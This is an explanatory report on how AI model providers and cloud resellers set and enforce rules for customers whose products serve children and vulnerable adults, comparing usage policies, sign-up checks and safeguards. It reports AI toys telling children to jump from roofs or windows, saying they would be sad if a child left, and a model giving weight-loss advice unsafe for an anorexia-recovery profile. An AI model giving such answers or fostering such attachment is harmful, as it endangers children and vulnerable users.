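# How foundation model providers police API customers who serve children and other vulnerable people

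## Who is who when a product runs on another company's model?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that other companies build products on. Providers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train these models and sell access to them. A deployer is a company that builds a product on a provider's model, such as a toy, a tutoring app or a mental health chatbot, and offers it to the public. Many documents call deployers "developers" or "operators" instead. The end user is whoever talks to the finished product. Providers also run their own products, such as ChatGPT and the Claude app. In these first-party products, the provider serves the end user directly.

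The model normally stays on the provider's servers, and the deployer's software reaches it through an API, an interface that sends text, sound or images to the model and returns its replies. To get access, the deployer agrees by contract to the provider's usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with the models. This arrangement gives the provider more power over its customers than most suppliers have. A maker of speakers or batteries can't see how its parts are used once they leave the factory, but a model provider's machines process every exchange between the model and the toy's owner, and the provider can cut off the toymaker's access.

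### From the child to the model and back

Suppose a six-year-old asks a talking bear where the matches are. The bear contains little hardware. *AI Teddy Bears*, one buyer's account of a cheap toy named Witpaw, describes a small computer, a speaker and a battery, but no chip that can run a model. At this stage the toymaker controls when the microphone records, and toymakers choose differently. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) compared several toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, written for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy, records only while the child presses a button in its paw. The robot Miko 3 waits for a wake word, then keeps recording for ten seconds after the child stops speaking. A plush rocket from the company Curio records whatever anyone says nearby while it is on.

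The recording then travels over the home Wi-Fi to a server that the toymaker runs. According to HackerNoon's *DIY LLM Toys*, a 2024 guide to building a toy on FoloToy's server software, the server sends the sound to a speech-to-text service and the resulting text to the model's API. As the model's words arrive, the server passes them to a text-to-speech service, and the toy plays the audio. Curio describes much the same sequence for its own products. Each service may belong to a different company. Murray and colleagues found that Curio's privacy policy names four possible recipients of a child's information: OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Azure Cognitive Services and Kids Web Services. Miko's policy lists only categories of recipient, and the testers could not find a privacy policy for Kumma.

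In a chain like this, converting speech to text removes the best clue to who is speaking. A six-year-old's voice makes the speaker's age obvious, but only the speech-to-text service receives the audio. The model receives just the words, and "where are the matches" reads the same from a child as from an adult who wants to light the stove.

In every conversation, the deployer sends the model a system prompt along with the user's question. This is a set of standing instructions that the end user usually never sees. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), a study in which young children designed talking toys, lists the parts of one in order: administrative and safety instructions, the toy's profile, some course material, guidance on using software tools, the toy's personality, and the format of its answers. The researchers' software also sent the twelve most recent messages and a running summary of the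 earlier ones. The deployer therefore wrote or assembled nearly all the text the model receives, apart from the child's own words.

The toymaker decides whether that text includes the child's age. Miko asks parents for a date of birth and Curio asks for an age. Kumma has no age setting, only a box where parents can describe the child, and nothing the PIRG testers typed there seemed to change the bear's answers. A toymaker that has the age may still not pass it on, in which case the provider sees only that a business customer has sent a question about matches.

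The provider controls how it trains the model, what it trains the model to refuse, and which automated checks run on the traffic. The reply comes back as text, which the toymaker can filter again before the bear speaks it. Nobody at either company reads the reply before the child hears it, which is the main difference from older talking toys. Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015 also sent children's speech to a server, but Murray and colleagues recount that its software picked the best match from thousands of lines that writers had composed in advance. Mattel could therefore check everything the doll would ever say, while a toymaker that uses a foundation model can only test samples and hope that they are representative.

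### Cloud resellers and downloadable models

A deployer can rent a model from a cloud company, along with servers and storage, instead of buying access from the provider. Amazon sells access through Bedrock, Microsoft through Azure, and Google through Google Cloud. This puts another company between provider and deployer, and how they divide the work varies by reseller.

On Bedrock, a deployer must follow more than one set of rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains that each model provider keeps its own acceptable use policy, while AWS runs abuse detection under a separate policy. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a seller's licence terms may apply as well. AWS also notes that customers who want Anthropic's models must submit a first-time usage form. A provider's sign-up check can therefore still apply when another company resells its models.

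Amazon does most of the monitoring. It uses classifiers, automated programs that label messages as likely or unlikely to break a rule. According to the European cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's models, except the downloadable ones, for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what a classifier has flagged. Some customers can get exemptions. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer with questions, and it can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or fails to answer. AWS states that it does not share this stored material with the model's maker. However, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to contract terms, recorded in September that AWS's terms still provided for sending content to Anthropic for abuse detection if the customer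 had opted in.

Microsoft does similar work for the OpenAI models it sells. Its own systems and staff analyse prompts and replies for signs of misuse, and according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, its help site, customers' data does not go to OpenAI. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. Microsoft also sells Claude, but according to Microsoft Learn, Anthropic manages the infrastructure and processes the prompts for that model, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. Google sells its own model, Gemini, through its own cloud, so it is an intermediary only when it resells another company's model, such as Claude.

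When a toy runs on a resold model, the company that wrote the usage policy may never see the toy's conversations with children, and the company that can see them may know the toymaker only as a cloud customer.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its maker's servers, which removes the provider from the chain. The system in *If My Toy Could Talk* ran a small version of Meta's Llama on the researchers' own server, so Meta had no traffic to monitor and no account to close. The researchers reached the model through software that copies the format of OpenAI's API, which means a deployer can switch from a hosted model to a downloaded one without rewriting much code. Some products let the buyer choose the model. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could switch to other companies' models on a website.

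### Who counts as vulnerable

"Vulnerable" here covers children, and adults for whom an ordinary reply carries an unusual risk: people in a mental health crisis, people with eating disorders, the bereaved, and older people with dementia. This report groups them together, though they have little in common medically, because what someone says in a conversation often doesn't reveal that they belong to one of these groups.

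Young children respond to a machine's answers differently than adults do. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, warns that children aged five and under cannot reliably tell AI from a real person. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) adds that generative AI can seem both authoritative and emotionally safe to children, which leads them to trust it too much. When a Common Sense tester with an account set to age six asked about "four twenty", a Bondu toy correctly explained the cannabis slang. When another tester, on an account set to age eight, asked where else to jump from, the Miko 3 toy suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, which an adult would not take seriously. The testers rated 27% of the toys' replies unsuitable for children, but they deliberately raised sensitive topics, so that rate does not represent everyday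 play.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the safety of a reply depends on the reader. They put everyday questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic reader and once for a particular person whose profile it was given. The same answers averaged about 5 ("safe") for the generic reader but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people.

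One profile described a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model recommended eating less than the body burns, weighing in once or twice a week and measuring the waist every fortnight. This is standard advice for most adults, but those habits can trigger a relapse in someone in recovery. The model mentioned a history of disordered eating only in its last line.

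Saying more about themselves only partly helps users. When the researchers added five personal facts to each question, the score for the most vulnerable group rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The exact figures call for some caution because no human experts checked the scoring. The researchers' instructions also allowed o3 to take off a point for highly vulnerable users, which may have created some of the gap. The direction of the result is harder to dismiss, because the flaw in the weight-loss advice is clear without a seven-point scale.

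For other groups, a chatbot's companionship is a greater danger than the information it gives. When PIRG's testers asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it answered that it would be very sad and that they meant a lot to it. Most adults would dismiss this, but a recent widower might not, and a person with dementia may not remember that they aren't talking to a person. People in a crisis may also talk for a long time. In an August 2025 statement quoted by Murray and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

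### Where a provider can act

A provider can protect children and other vulnerable people from a customer's product by writing conditions into the contract, asking questions at sign-up before the customer has built anything, monitoring the product in use, and suspending a customer that breaks the rules.

In its guidelines for organisations that serve minors, Anthropic tells these customers to add safeguards such as age checks and content filters, and says it may supply a child-safety system prompt. It also says it will audit them periodically, and warns that a customer whose violation rate stays high may lose its account. Providers differ most visibly at sign-up. When PIRG tried to open developer accounts with five providers, only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors, according to Landymore in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. OpenAI suspended the maker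 of Kumma in November 2025, OPB reported in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

Some providers bar children from their own chatbots but let other companies use their models to build products for children. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic sets its minimum age at 18. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that no one under 13 may use any of its models, yet it lets several toymakers build on them. Anthropic permits products for minors if the deployer adds safeguards. Google forbids such products, though PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG reports, told Landymore it made no sense for companies without a child-safe chatbot of their own to let "anyone with a credit card" build one for children.

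The providers reply that deployers should do this work. Anthropic argues in its *Child safety guidance for developers* that developers are best placed to deal with the risks because they control a product's design and user base. OpenAI likewise referred PIRG to its usage policies, which require deployers to keep minors safe. The argument has some merit. A toymaker knows that its customers are children and can rule out whole subjects that adults have every right to ask about, while the operator of a general chatbot has to guess which users are children.

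PIRG's own tests lend the argument some support. Curio's rocket and Miko 3 deflected most questions about dangerous household objects, while Kumma answered many of them. The testers could not establish exactly which models the first two toys used, but Curio names OpenAI among its suppliers, so at least part of the difference probably came from the toymakers' own safeguards. The comparison also shows the weakness of relying on toymakers for safeguards, because a provider that asks nothing at sign-up cannot tell a careful toymaker from a careless one until children are already using the toy.

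## What do providers require of products that children will use?

Google bans products for anyone under 18, while Anthropic and OpenAI allow children's products under certain conditions. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, requires business users of its API to be adults, but the clause that lets them offer the model to the public sets no minimum age for the people who use it.

A deployer has to look in several places to find these rules. Google's are in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, and, for cloud customers, in its *Cloud Service Specific Terms*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers every customer and refers those who serve minors to separate guidelines. OpenAI explained its rules on minors in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), posted on 29 September, and its *Business terms* restrict what customers may do with children's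 data. xAI's business customers now sign with SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), whose *Terms of Service* (2026) date from 27 October.

| Provider and date of text | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Products for under-18s | What the deployer must do | Stated sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 23 March 2026 | 13, or younger on an account that a parent supervises | Barred, including products that under-18s are likely to use | Keep under-18s out | On the cloud platform, immediate suspension or termination on suspicion |
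| Anthropic, current in December 2026 | 18 | Allowed | Add safety features such as age checks, filtering and monitoring; obey child privacy law; tell users they are talking to AI | Warning, throttling, suspension or termination |
| OpenAI, 29 September 2025 | 13, with a parent's permission up to 18 | Allowed | Keep sexual and other age-inappropriate content from minors; under the older business contract, get parents' consent and send no personal data of under-13s | Ban; if an end user tries to make CSAM, the deployer first gets notice and a chance to remove that user |
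| SpaceXSI, 27 October 2026 | 13 | No age limit in the clause on end users | Hold enforceable terms of service with every end user | Blocking without notice; suspension, usually after at least two business days to fix the problem |

### Google's ban and the word "likely"

Google bars any service "directed towards" under-18s, including toys and nursery-rhyme apps. It makes no exception for careful toymakers or well-filtered tutoring apps, and the rule is the same for a seventeen-year-old as for a four-year-old. The clause predates the recent trouble over AI toys, as the same sentence appeared in Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), in force from 20 May of that year. PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers said they used Gemini. If they did, the sellers were breaking Google's terms.

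Google also sells Gemini through Google Cloud. The Gemini API terms expressly do not govern direct use of Google's cloud services, but the cloud terms contain the same age restriction, so it still applies to a toymaker who buys Gemini that way. The cloud terms add that Google may immediately suspend or end a customer's use of its generative AI on any suspicion that the customer has broken the age rule. Google has the same power over customers who use Gemini's output to copy or replace its models, but not over those who break the neighbouring restriction on clinical use. Google repeats the age clause word for word for its air-gapped cloud, which runs cut off from the internet.

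Google Cloud's terms don't make it obvious whether the age clause covers other companies' models rented through it. Google applies the clause to its generative AI services, but it treats other companies' models as separate offerings with their own terms. Anthropic would let a tutoring company build for children on Claude, but whether the company may do so through Google Cloud depends on which provision governs.

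The rest of the clause is harder for general-purpose apps, because it covers any service that under-18s are "likely" to access. The maker of a free language-learning app may advertise only to adults and still know that teenagers use it. Whether a product is directed towards children depends largely on the company's intentions, but this test depends on who actually uses the product. Google's Gemini terms do not define "likely" or give a share of young users below which an app complies.

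On Google's cloud forum, a developer called masachika asked in *Question Regarding Age Restrictions for the Gemini API* whether a company could rely on the date of birth that people enter when they register. Another member replied that it generally could, provided the app's terms made the age limit clear and the company enforced appropriate checks, and suggested stronger verification for riskier uses. The developer agreed to build it that way. The reply doesn't bind Google, and it is a generous reading of the terms. If the app appeals to fourteen-year-olds, some of them will get past the check by entering a false year, and on a literal reading the company is still in breach.

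If Google applied the clause literally, it would lose a good part of the market for consumer apps, so presumably it doesn't. The wording still gives Google grounds to drop almost any popular consumer app at short notice, which is useful to Google but does little to help developers work out whether their apps comply.

Regulators use the same phrase for a different purpose. Britain's Children's Code applies to any service that children are likely to access, as ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service* notes, and it requires companies to design those services with children in mind. Google's terms instead prohibit companies from using its models in such services.

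In 2025 Google began to open its own Gemini app to under-13s whose parents supervise their accounts, so it evidently considers Gemini suitable for children in some circumstances. Its ban on API customers offering Gemini to children seems to reflect who runs the product more than what the model can do. Google can set the filters and parental controls in its own app, but it would have to trust a toymaker to do the same.

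### Does Anthropic require its safeguards or recommend them?

In May 2024, Anthropic began allowing other companies to use its API in products for minors if they added safety features and told users that they were dealing with AI. Anthropic gave tutoring and test preparation as examples of how young people might benefit.

Anthropic's binding rule is one sentence in its Usage Policy: products serving minors "must comply" with the company's guidelines for organisations that serve minors, and with all applicable laws. The same policy applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud company.

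In the guidelines themselves, however, Anthropic switches to "should". It says organisations should add safety features suited to their product, which "may include" age verification, content filtering, ways to monitor and report problems, and educational material for the young users. It also says they should state publicly that they comply with child privacy law. Anthropic uses "must" only for the duty to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. In its child safety guidance for developers, Anthropic says the same guidelines set out the safeguards it "requires", but in the next sentence it calls them "a range of possible measures".

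A toymaker that wanted to do as little as possible could argue that a duty to comply with a recommendation is only a duty to consider it, and that no single item on a list of possible measures is compulsory. Anthropic has the stronger case on the first point, since "must comply" would mean very little if a customer could read the guidelines and do nothing. The toymaker may well be right on the second. The guidelines require some safeguards but let the toymaker choose which, so a company with a good content filter and no age check could fairly say that it had complied.

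The guidelines are also lenient about timing. If an organisation has a high violation rate and has not added the safeguards, Anthropic "may ask" it to add them. Suspension may follow only if the organisation refuses or the rate stays high. By then children have been using the product for some time, because a violation rate can only come from actual conversations. Anthropic can act sooner under its general Usage Policy, which allows it to warn, throttle, suspend or terminate any customer it suspects of a breach.

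Some of the measures suit a website better than a toy. Anthropic describes age verification as a way to ensure that only the intended users get in, but a plush bear for a four-year-old has no login, so in practice the check would fall on the parent who sets it up. The disclosure rule is similarly hard to apply. Anthropic requires the notice at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface, and for a toy without a screen, the closest thing to an interface may be the parent's phone. A line of text in the phone app could arguably satisfy the rule without informing the child. A spoken reminder at the start of each session would reach the child, but Common Sense Media warns that under-fives cannot reliably tell AI from a person, which suggests that many would not understand it.

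Anthropic counts everyone under 18 as a minor, whatever the local law, and its guidelines do not vary with age. A homework app for sixteen-year-olds and a talking toy for toddlers therefore start from the same list. This makes the flexible wording easier to defend, because fixed measures strict enough for the toddler would make the homework app close to useless. But flexible wording also lets deployers decide what suits their users, which careless deployers will do badly.

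Other parts of the policy apply to some children's products even if no child talks to the model. If a school uses Claude to choose between applicants, to mark an exam that decides graduation (unless it is multiple-choice), or to find a pupil guilty of cheating, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone acts on it. An app that explains fractions doesn't need this review. Anthropic also requires human control over robots that move among people, but exempts household devices that stay within built-in safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. Most toy robots would presumably be exempt.

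### OpenAI's rules and the data of children under 13

OpenAI mostly lists harms and leaves the choice of safeguards to the deployer. It forbids anyone from using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise a person under 18. According to its September 2025 post, this covers grooming, graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, unhealthy dieting or exercise, shaming a minor's body, dangerous challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and access to age-restricted goods. OpenAI also bars developers of "tools targeted at minors" from allowing sexually explicit or suggestive content in their products, which implies that it permits tools for minors.

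"Targeted at" is a narrower test than Google's. A general chat app popular with fourteen-year-olds is probably not targeted at them, so it can allow more than a children's app can, but it still must not expose them to the listed harms. To follow that second rule, the company needs some idea of which users are fourteen, and OpenAI lets the company decide how to find out.

A rule about harms has an advantage over a list of required measures, because a deployer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to the filter that failed to stop it. But compliance is much harder to check in advance. Before launch, a toymaker can tell the provider whether its toy has an age check and a filter, but nobody knows whether the toy will ever encourage a dangerous stunt.

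OpenAI's strictest rule on young children concerns their data. Under the *Business terms*, an older form of its contract with business customers, a customer may not "send us any personal information of children under 13", or of anyone below the local age of digital consent. The same clause says the customer may not let minors use the services without a parent's consent, which implies that minors may use a customer's product if their parents agree. But the rule on personal information makes that very hard to arrange for a young child.

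A six-year-old might tell her talking bear that her name is Ana, that she goes to the school by the church and that her brother is ill. Once the toymaker's software passes her words to the model, the toymaker has, on a plain reading, sent OpenAI the personal information of a child under 13. It could try to remove names and places first, but young children volunteer such details constantly and in no predictable form. A filter that caught all of them would leave little for the bear to respond to.

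The clause is stricter in parts of Europe because the age of digital consent is higher there. According to ConductAtlas, that age ranges from 13 to 16 across EU countries. Where it is 16, the clause also covers the personal data of a fifteen-year-old who uses a revision app.

The clause may explain how OpenAI can bar children under 13 from using its models and still sell access to toymakers. The two policies are compatible if a toymaker can build on the model without sending OpenAI anything that identifies a child, but it is doubtful that any talking toy does this. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI as a possible recipient of children's information, which would be hard to reconcile with the clause if Curio had signed the version of the contract that contains it.

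OpenAI's newer Services Agreement lets customers build the API into their own applications and offer these to end users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, apply alongside it and set no age limit for products built on the API. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* place the same ban on collecting under-13s' personal information on developers whose apps work inside ChatGPT. For ChatGPT itself, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* lists a minimum age of 13 and parental responsibility for users aged 13 to 17.

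xAI's contract raises the question of whether a child can be an end user in the legal sense. SpaceXSI makes each customer promise to keep "legally enforceable terms of service" with all its end users, and holds the customer fully liable for whatever those users do. A court would not normally hold a six-year-old to a contract. A toymaker would have to get the parent to accept the terms and hope that this counted. SpaceXSI probably didn't have toys in mind when it drafted the clause, which seems designed to protect SpaceXSI from the customer's users, and not the other way round.

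Meta bars children under 13 from its own chatbot but has little control over a toymaker that downloads its Llama models. Enforcing any condition in the licence therefore depends on the toymaker's good faith or on a lawsuit.

### The safeguards that providers supply

Providers apply some protections regardless of what the deployer wants. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors, looks for such requests across its services, and reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Claude also does not produce photorealistic images or video, so it cannot be used to generate photorealistic abuse imagery. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse such requests and reports offenders to NCMEC. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content related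 to child sexual abuse, and Google incorporates that policy into its API and cloud contracts.

These protections deal mainly with adults who want to abuse children. Toy testers worried about a different kind of answer, such as one telling a child where else to jump from, which can pass every check for sexual abuse.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that every developer ban child exploitation in their product's terms, give users a way to report it, and send OpenAI safety identifiers, which are scrambled codes that tie each request to one end user. It suggests that developers whose products handle images also consider perceptual hashing, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint that survives resizing and compression. Software then compares that fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Developers need both the software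 and the list, and not every supplier offers both. Matching can't identify new images, so OpenAI also points to classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse.

Most of these tools come from other organisations, including the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance that offers small companies free help. Anthropic recommends the same three but does not require customers to use any particular supplier. OpenAI itself offers its Moderation API, which checks text and images for harmful content. The category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, and OpenAI warns that it does not replace dedicated detection.

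This advice is useful for a tutoring app where pupils upload photographs of their homework, but a toy bear without a camera has no images to match. OpenAI describes the recommendations as a starting point, not "a universal standard of care". A developer who skips some of them has not necessarily broken its contract, and one who follows them all can't claim to have done everything necessary. The developer remains responsible for ensuring that its users obey the law.

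Anthropic's main offer for children's products is a child-safety system prompt that it "may provide". If it does, organisations serving minors should use it alongside their own safety features, because Anthropic accepts that such measures are "not infallible". A system prompt can tell the model to use simple words, avoid certain subjects and send a frightened child to a parent. The deployer still has to build the features that establish the user's age, limit how long a child talks to the product, and alert someone when a conversation goes wrong, because a system prompt can't do these things.

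Google has little reason to make tools for products it forbids, but it does supply general safety filters and lets customers choose the settings. Under the Gemini API terms, an app that loosens the filters may need Google's approval, while cloud customers are solely responsible for whether and how they use them. The maker of the language-learning app knows it has teenage users and should set the filters with them in mind, but doing so openly would mean admitting that it has an audience the contract doesn't allow.

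The most specific help that providers have given developers so far concerns teenage users. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI released six safety policies for developers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. Each policy is a prompt that defines what counts as a violation, written for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight model for classifying content.

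The deployer gives gpt-oss-safeguard one of the policies together with a message from either the child or the chatbot. The model reasons about whether the message falls under the policy's definition and returns a decision. The deployer's software must then act on the decision by blocking the reply, replacing it with a safer one, or passing it to a member of staff. For example, if a chatbot is about to suggest the roof as a good place to jump from, gpt-oss-safeguard should flag the sentence under the policy on dangerous activities, and the software can stop it before it reaches the child. A deployer can also run the same check on stored conversations to find out how often such replies get through.

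Small companies find the definitions hard to write. A rule such as "no dangerous content" is too vague for software to apply consistently, and a stricter one may block a biology lesson. OpenAI drew on advice from Common Sense Media and from everyone.ai, an organisation that works on AI and children. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media welcomed the policies as a safety floor and said that many developers had been starting from scratch. Because the policies and the classifier are free to download, a company can use them with any model, including one it runs on its own server. Few other safeguards from a provider work when the provider has no part in the product.

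The deployer must still run a second model and decide what to do with borderline cases. If the deployer wants to stop a bad reply before the child hears it, the toy has to wait for the second model to classify the reply before speaking. OpenAI gave no error rates in the announcement, so the deployer also has to test how much the classifier misses in its own product. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point, asks developers to combine them with user controls and monitoring, and acknowledges that they do not include everything it uses internally.

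The policies also leave out the youngest users. OpenAI wrote them around risks that research associates with teenagers, while many AI toys are for children of primary-school age or below. A six-year-old is more likely to believe whatever a toy says than to ask it about extreme diets. If OpenAI's position is that no one under 13 uses its models, the company can't easily publish a safety policy for six-year-olds, even though some of its customers sell products for them.

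All six policies concern the content of a message, but a chatbot can harm a child without saying anything they prohibit. For example, when Miko 3 told a tester that it would be very sad if they left, it said nothing violent, sexual or dangerous. Mathilde Cerioli, the chief scientist of everyone.ai, said that her organisation had written its own first policy on chatbot behaviour, focused on exclusivity and overreliance.

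## What do providers require of products for adults at risk?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have rules for products that children might use, but none of them has an equivalent set for products aimed at vulnerable adults. The rules that protect adults depend mostly on what a product does, such as recommending a medicine, rather than on who uses it. For example, two of the 18 help articles listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards* index advise organisations on protecting children, but no title mentions older, disabled or bereaved people.

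Anthropic's revised usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and the current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes to its policy as clarifications. The table shows how these policies, and Google's terms for the Gemini API, apply to three imagined products: a chatbot that treats adults for depression, a companion app for lonely adults, and a talking device that keeps a person with dementia company at home.

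| Product | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | A qualified person reviews any diagnosis or treatment advice before the user sees it; users know that AI produced it | A licensed professional has "appropriate involvement" in advice that requires a licence; the AI claims no credentials | Barred if it gives medical advice, forms part of clinical practice or needs a medical device regulator's approval |
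| Companion app | Users know they are talking to AI; no erotic chat; no manipulation that impairs decisions | No deceit; no exploiting people's vulnerabilities | No sexually explicit content; no passing off AI text as human in order to deceive |
| Device for people with dementia | As for the companion app, plus no exploiting age or disability; human supervision if it gives drugs or controls locks | As for the companion app, plus human review of high-stakes medical actions | As for the companion app, plus no medical advice; no robotics models in safety-critical healthcare |

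### Medical advice and the therapy chatbot

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on health. Its high-risk use case requirements cover eleven areas, including law, lending, housing, employment and medicine. In medicine, Anthropic counts a product as high-risk if it diagnoses a condition, recommends or changes a treatment or dose, or interprets someone's symptoms to advise them. It explicitly includes assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition. Deciding who receives a treatment, or how long they wait for it, is a separate high-risk area.

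A deployer whose product makes such a recommendation must have a qualified person "meaningfully review" it before anyone receives it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for what the user is told. The deployer must also tell the user clearly that AI produced the recommendation, though it need not name Claude.

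Suppose a man tells a therapy chatbot at two in the morning that his antidepressant makes him sick and he wants to take less of it. If the chatbot drafts a reply telling him to halve the dose, Anthropic's rule requires a clinician to approve it before he sees it. That is nearly impossible in a live chat unless clinicians are on duty all night, so the rule suits a product that drafts replies for a therapist far better than one that replaces the therapist.

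Anthropic exempts from review general information about conditions and treatments, "wellness content" about subjects such as sleep and stress, and help with understanding a diagnosis that a professional has already given. A breathing exercise offered to anyone who feels tense clearly counts as wellness. A six-week course of exercises, chosen because a user scored badly on a depression questionnaire, looks more like treatment. A company can't avoid the review by calling that course wellness, because the definition depends on what the product does. Users decide what to ask, so someone may start with a question about sleep and be asking about their own medication by the third message. The deployer's software has to detect that change.

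*Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic says the duties are unchanged and only the list of areas has become more precise. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited these duties to consumer-facing output, excluding dealings between businesses. The current text applies to anyone whose product makes a high-risk recommendation, so a therapy company that sells through employers has the same duties as one that sells to the public.

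OpenAI's rule is shorter and leaves more to the deployer. It prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The previous version, quoted in Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, banned the "provision" of such advice without saying who was providing it to whom. The new wording places the duty more clearly on deployers.

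OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement", so it might accept a psychologist who designed the exercises and reads a sample of conversations each week. Anthropic would not, because it requires the review to happen before the user receives the advice. OpenAI's rule depends on local law, because it covers only advice that requires a licence. Where anyone may call themselves a life coach, a coaching app that talks to depressed people could fall outside it. OpenAI separately forbids deployers from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials, which should rule out a chatbot introduced as "Dr Anna, your therapist".

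Google forbids using the Gemini API in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, even under a doctor's supervision. It also bars any use that a medical device regulator oversees or has to approve. As a result, a company that runs trials and applies for approval of its depression treatment cannot use Gemini, while a company that sells a similar chatbot for "everyday stress" without going to a regulator may be able to. Google presumably wants to keep its models out of regulated medicine, which is understandable for a supplier worried about liability, but the rule does little to protect a depressed person who downloads the stress app.

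### What happens when a user is in crisis?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all prohibit the use of their models to promote or facilitate self-harm. Anthropic and OpenAI also prohibit promoting or facilitating eating disorders, and Anthropic's list of prohibited uses includes requests for ways to restrict food, purge or exercise to compensate for eating. These bans would cover a website that encourages starvation, but they are less useful for judging a therapy chatbot, because its users will mention suicide for good reasons and its most likely failure is a clumsy or inattentive answer.

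A ban can also be too broad for products that serve adults at risk. The 1 April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for cloud customers prohibits content that "describes" self-injury, as well as content that praises or encourages it. Read literally, this would stop a therapy chatbot from processing a patient's account of her own self-harm. Microsoft probably doesn't apply it that way, but a cautious deployer would want written confirmation.

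None of these policies requires a deployer to show a crisis line, alert a human or end a conversation that is going badly. OpenAI does more in ChatGPT, which, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety*, offers local crisis resources, encourages people to contact professionals or those close to them, and directs the most serious cases to emergency help. Someone who uses a therapy app built on an OpenAI model can count on these safeguards only if the app's maker has added them.

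In January 2023, the peer-support service Koko disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-3 in replies to people seeking help, an early example of AI-written support that still does not fit the rules neatly. On 9 November 2022, OpenAI had stopped requiring developers to register their applications, and it was relying on automated and manual monitoring instead. On 15 February 2023, OpenAI published more specific guidance on industries it considered high-risk.

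A few kind sentences to someone who feels alone are neither a diagnosis nor licensed advice, so today neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would require a professional to review them. It is less clear whether a service that sends such messages must disclose its use of AI. Anthropic requires disclosure from chatbots and agents that communicate directly with the public, but the rule may not apply when a volunteer sends a message that Claude drafted, because the recipient is arguably dealing with a person. OpenAI bans deceit in general terms but has no separate disclosure rule in its usage policies. Microsoft comes closest to covering this case, because it requires customers to disclose AI-generated output so that users are unlikely to be deceived into thinking it is authentic.

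### The companion app

The makers of companion apps want their customers to grow attached to the product, and no provider's usage policy directly addresses attachment. Anthropic prohibits erotic chats and applies its AI disclosure rule to companion apps as it does to children's products. Anthropic also bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions. An app might break that rule if it begged a lonely man not to log off each night, but it would not break it merely by being pleasant and always available, even if he stopped seeing his friends.

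OpenAI bans using its services to manipulate people or "exploit people's vulnerabilities". That phrase is broad enough to cover loneliness, but OpenAI does not define it or give companion apps as an example. Its usage policies contain no general ban on erotic conversation between a chatbot and a consenting adult. Google prohibits content made for sexual gratification, but has no rule on chatbot friendship or romance without such content.

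OpenAI treats emotional reliance as a safety problem in ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI trained the default model to notice when someone uses it as a main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with other people and professionals. OpenAI has not made this a rule for deployers. A companion app's system prompt could tell the model to play a devoted partner who is always waiting, and the usage policies would address this only through their general language on manipulation and vulnerability.

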